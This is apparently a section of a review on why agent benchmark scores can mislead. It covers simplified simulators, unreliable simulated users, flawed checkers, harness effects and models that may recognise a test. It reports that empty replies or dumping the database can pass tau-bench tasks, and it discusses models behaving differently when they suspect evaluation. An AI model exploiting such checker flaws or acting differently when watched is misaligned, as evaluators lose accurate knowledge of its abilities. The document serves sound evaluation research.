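A simulator can run without errors and still have simpler rules than the service it imitates. Yang and colleagues' 35 simulated services have 809 tools. A team of engineers wrote the tools from the real services' documentation with the help of coding agents, and the code passes 33,000 automated tests. Such tests can confirm that the tools do what their developers intended, but only a comparison with the live service can show whether the documentation was accurate and complete.

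Each task in *MultiVerse* also runs in a separate copy of the services, and the same calls always have the same results. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues isolate every attempt because sharing a database between attempts would make measures such as pass@k unreliable. Isolation makes scores fair and repeatable, but it also means that no coworker ever changes a record while the agent is working on it.

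In a real office, someone could cancel the record's approval between the agent's calls to *approve* and *send*. A careful agent would check the approval again just before sending. In an isolated simulator, that check is a wasted call, so an efficiency score would penalise the agent for a good habit. Permissions that expire and changes that take a minute to appear raise the same problem.

It is hard to say how much these simplifications raise scores. In *ScrambleToolBench*, random time-outs lowered the average completion rate from 32% to 26%. There seems to be no similar figure for the effect of permissions or other users. Simplification can also lower a score if the agent tries to use a feature of the real service that the simulator lacks.

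A tool's replies matter as well as its rules. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) changed what tools returned in five existing tests, including both parts of τ-bench, and left the models as they were. The command for changing folders confirmed the new location and listed its contents. The airline's booking tool indicated whether the policy allowed changes to a booking. Some tools returned the result of the call that usually came next.

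Success rates rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the test. The gain was 11.8 points on tasks the researchers had studied when designing the changes and 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside. The second figure is a fairer estimate, although it comes from only 20 tasks per test and three models from 2025. Some changes also automated part of the agent's work, such as sorting products by price, so not all of the gain came from better information about the state.

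The clearest example is in the medical records test, where the tool for fetching records returned only some of them by default and GPT-4.1 often didn't realise there were more. This mistake caused 10 of its 11 failures on the 30 tasks studied. Once the tool reported how many records remained, that kind of failure disappeared. The agent still failed five tasks, four of them because it now read so much that it ran out of space in its context window.

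A simulator with unusually informative replies will therefore make an agent look better than it would with the real service. A simulator can also make an agent look worse. In *MCP-Persona*, the simulator written from documentation alone gave generic error messages where the real Lark server returned specific codes, so an agent would have had to guess a precondition it could have learned from the real message.

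### Simulated users who make mistakes

The language model that plays the customer can also change the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated users that reveal information too early, make up facts about the state, or end the conversation too soon. If the user volunteers everything, the agent does not have to work out what it needs to know, and an invented order number can make the task impossible.

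Such errors were common in early benchmarks. According to Yang and colleagues, τ²-bench found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulated user from the original τ-bench. The rate was 16% in a new set of telecom tasks that restricted what the simulated user could do. *MultiVerse* restricts its simulated user further, to answering questions about a short list of facts. Human reviewers found no violations of its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations.

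A simulated user that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, using the same agent. The simulated users varied less than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

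Simulated users can make agents look better or worse than real users do, so no single correction would turn a simulated score into a human one. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with these people, simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were also a worse stand-in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

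In 100 of the tasks in *MultiVerse*, the agent needs a fact that only the user knows, and the simulated user reveals it only if asked. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without getting any reply from the user, and only 4.7% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% when the user did reply. Most of the agents that never asked would have looked more capable if the simulated user had volunteered the fact.

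### Checkers that pass idle agents or reject good work

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a valid test. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the checker should pass the agent only if it solved the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks and seven with their checkers.

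One of the ten was τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent that printed the whole database in its reply would pass another 2% of the airline tasks, because the checker only looks for certain words.

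The 38% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues attribute to this flaw applies to an agent with no ability at all. A real agent's score is too high only to the extent that it passes these tasks for the wrong reason, such as getting confused and never changing anything. An agent that reads the policy and refuses deserves the pass. The flaw therefore inflates weak agents' scores most and makes the difference between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is. *Plancraft* avoids the problem by requiring the agent to state that a task is impossible.

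Others have since found and corrected further faults in the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. The leaderboard now offers a version with the other 26. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the excluded faults, including answer keys that contain the wrong passenger details or require the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy.

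The benchmark's developers have also released a revised version, τ³-bench, which came out on 18 March 2026 according to Barres, the lead author of τ²-bench. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, credits many of the corrections to an audit by Amazon and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. The revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, so scores from before and after it are not comparable.

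*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that the revision changed the customers' instructions and the expected actions but left the unclear parts of the policy as they were. Two tasks depend on the same clause, yet the right answer is to allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other. An agent can read such a clause sensibly and still fail, which makes it appear not to know the rules. Even with corrected instructions and answer keys, an agent that does nothing can pass a task whose right outcome is no change, unless the checker looks at what the agent told the customer.

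Checkers can also mark correct work as wrong. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied partly on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. This lowered the score of the best open agent of the time by 28 percentage points. Using real services doesn't guarantee a more accurate score, because the services can change after the checker is written.

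In *MultiVerse*, Yang and colleagues looked for attempts on which a program and a language-model judge disagreed about the final state. They estimated from a sample of these that the program had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts, then corrected the program. They also confirmed that at least one model had solved 394 of the 396 tasks. This is good evidence that almost all the tasks are possible, although a checker could still reject some valid solutions.

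### Harnesses and interrupted runs

Yang and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, three times per task, for 71,280 attempts. One harness was a simple loop, and the other four were products that people use. On average, the four products scored 0.05 percentage points below the simple loop. But on tasks that require asking the user a question, the harness OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7.

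In one such task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 calls in the OpenClaw harness, searching for a fact that only the user knew. In the simple loop, it asked the user for that fact. The model knew the same things about the tools in both cases, so a low score in one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks that knowledge.

Much of what looks like a harness effect on individual tasks is chance. When the researchers ran the same model on the same task in the simple loop and in another harness, the results differed 24.7% of the time. When they repeated a task in the same harness, the results differed 21.7% of the time. A researcher who ran each harness only once could easily mistake this variation for a difference between harnesses.

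The ranking of models was more stable. Across the whole benchmark, no model moved more than two places when the harness changed. Comparing models is therefore safer than claiming how well any one of them can do. A harness can have larger effects when it changes what the model can remember or calculate, as with the games in *Learn2Play Bench*.

Technical faults can lower scores too. Yang and colleagues found in the code of AppWorld, another simulated test, that a failure at the company hosting the model can use up some of the agent's permitted steps, and the attempt still counts. In their own benchmark, they discard and rerun attempts that such failures interrupt.

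### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is in a test might use its tools differently. It might be more careful about side effects than it would be at work, or less careful because it assumes that no real customer exists. None of these studies measures the difference, so the size and direction of the effect on tool use remain open. (Recognising a familiar planning puzzle under random names is a separate matter.)

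The services in *MultiVerse* have invented names, such as "gridwell_mail" for Gmail, which could reveal to a model that they aren't real. A pilot study with three models found no statistically significant difference in success between the real and invented names. But the models may have recognised the test under both sets of names, and they may have acted more carefully under one set without succeeding more often.

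A better experiment would keep the tools, starting state and request the same, and vary only the signs of a test, such as invented company names or suspiciously tidy records. The experimenter would then compare how often the model made unauthorised changes and skipped confirmations in each version, as well as how often it succeeded. Asking the model afterwards whether it thought the task was real would show whether the signs had made it suspect a test.

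### When a simpler simulator is the right choice

A simple simulator can be better than a realistic one. The three-tool record is a good test of whether an agent knows that *edit* cancels an approval, as long as the real tool follows the same rule. Random delays and forgetful customers would give the agent other reasons to fail, and the experimenter would need many more runs to tell the causes of failure apart. With a simple simulator, the experimenter can also start every attempt from the same state, list all the valid plans, and let the agent make mistakes that would be unacceptable with real accounts.

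A simplified simulation is the wrong choice for estimating how often an agent would succeed at a particular company. For that, the experimenter can add complications one at a time, as Toh and colleagues did with random failures and changing names, and see which ones lower the score. Adding them all at once would show only that the agent had failed. If an agent handles a record correctly until a second user starts cancelling approvals, it knows the rule but doesn't check whether the state has changed.
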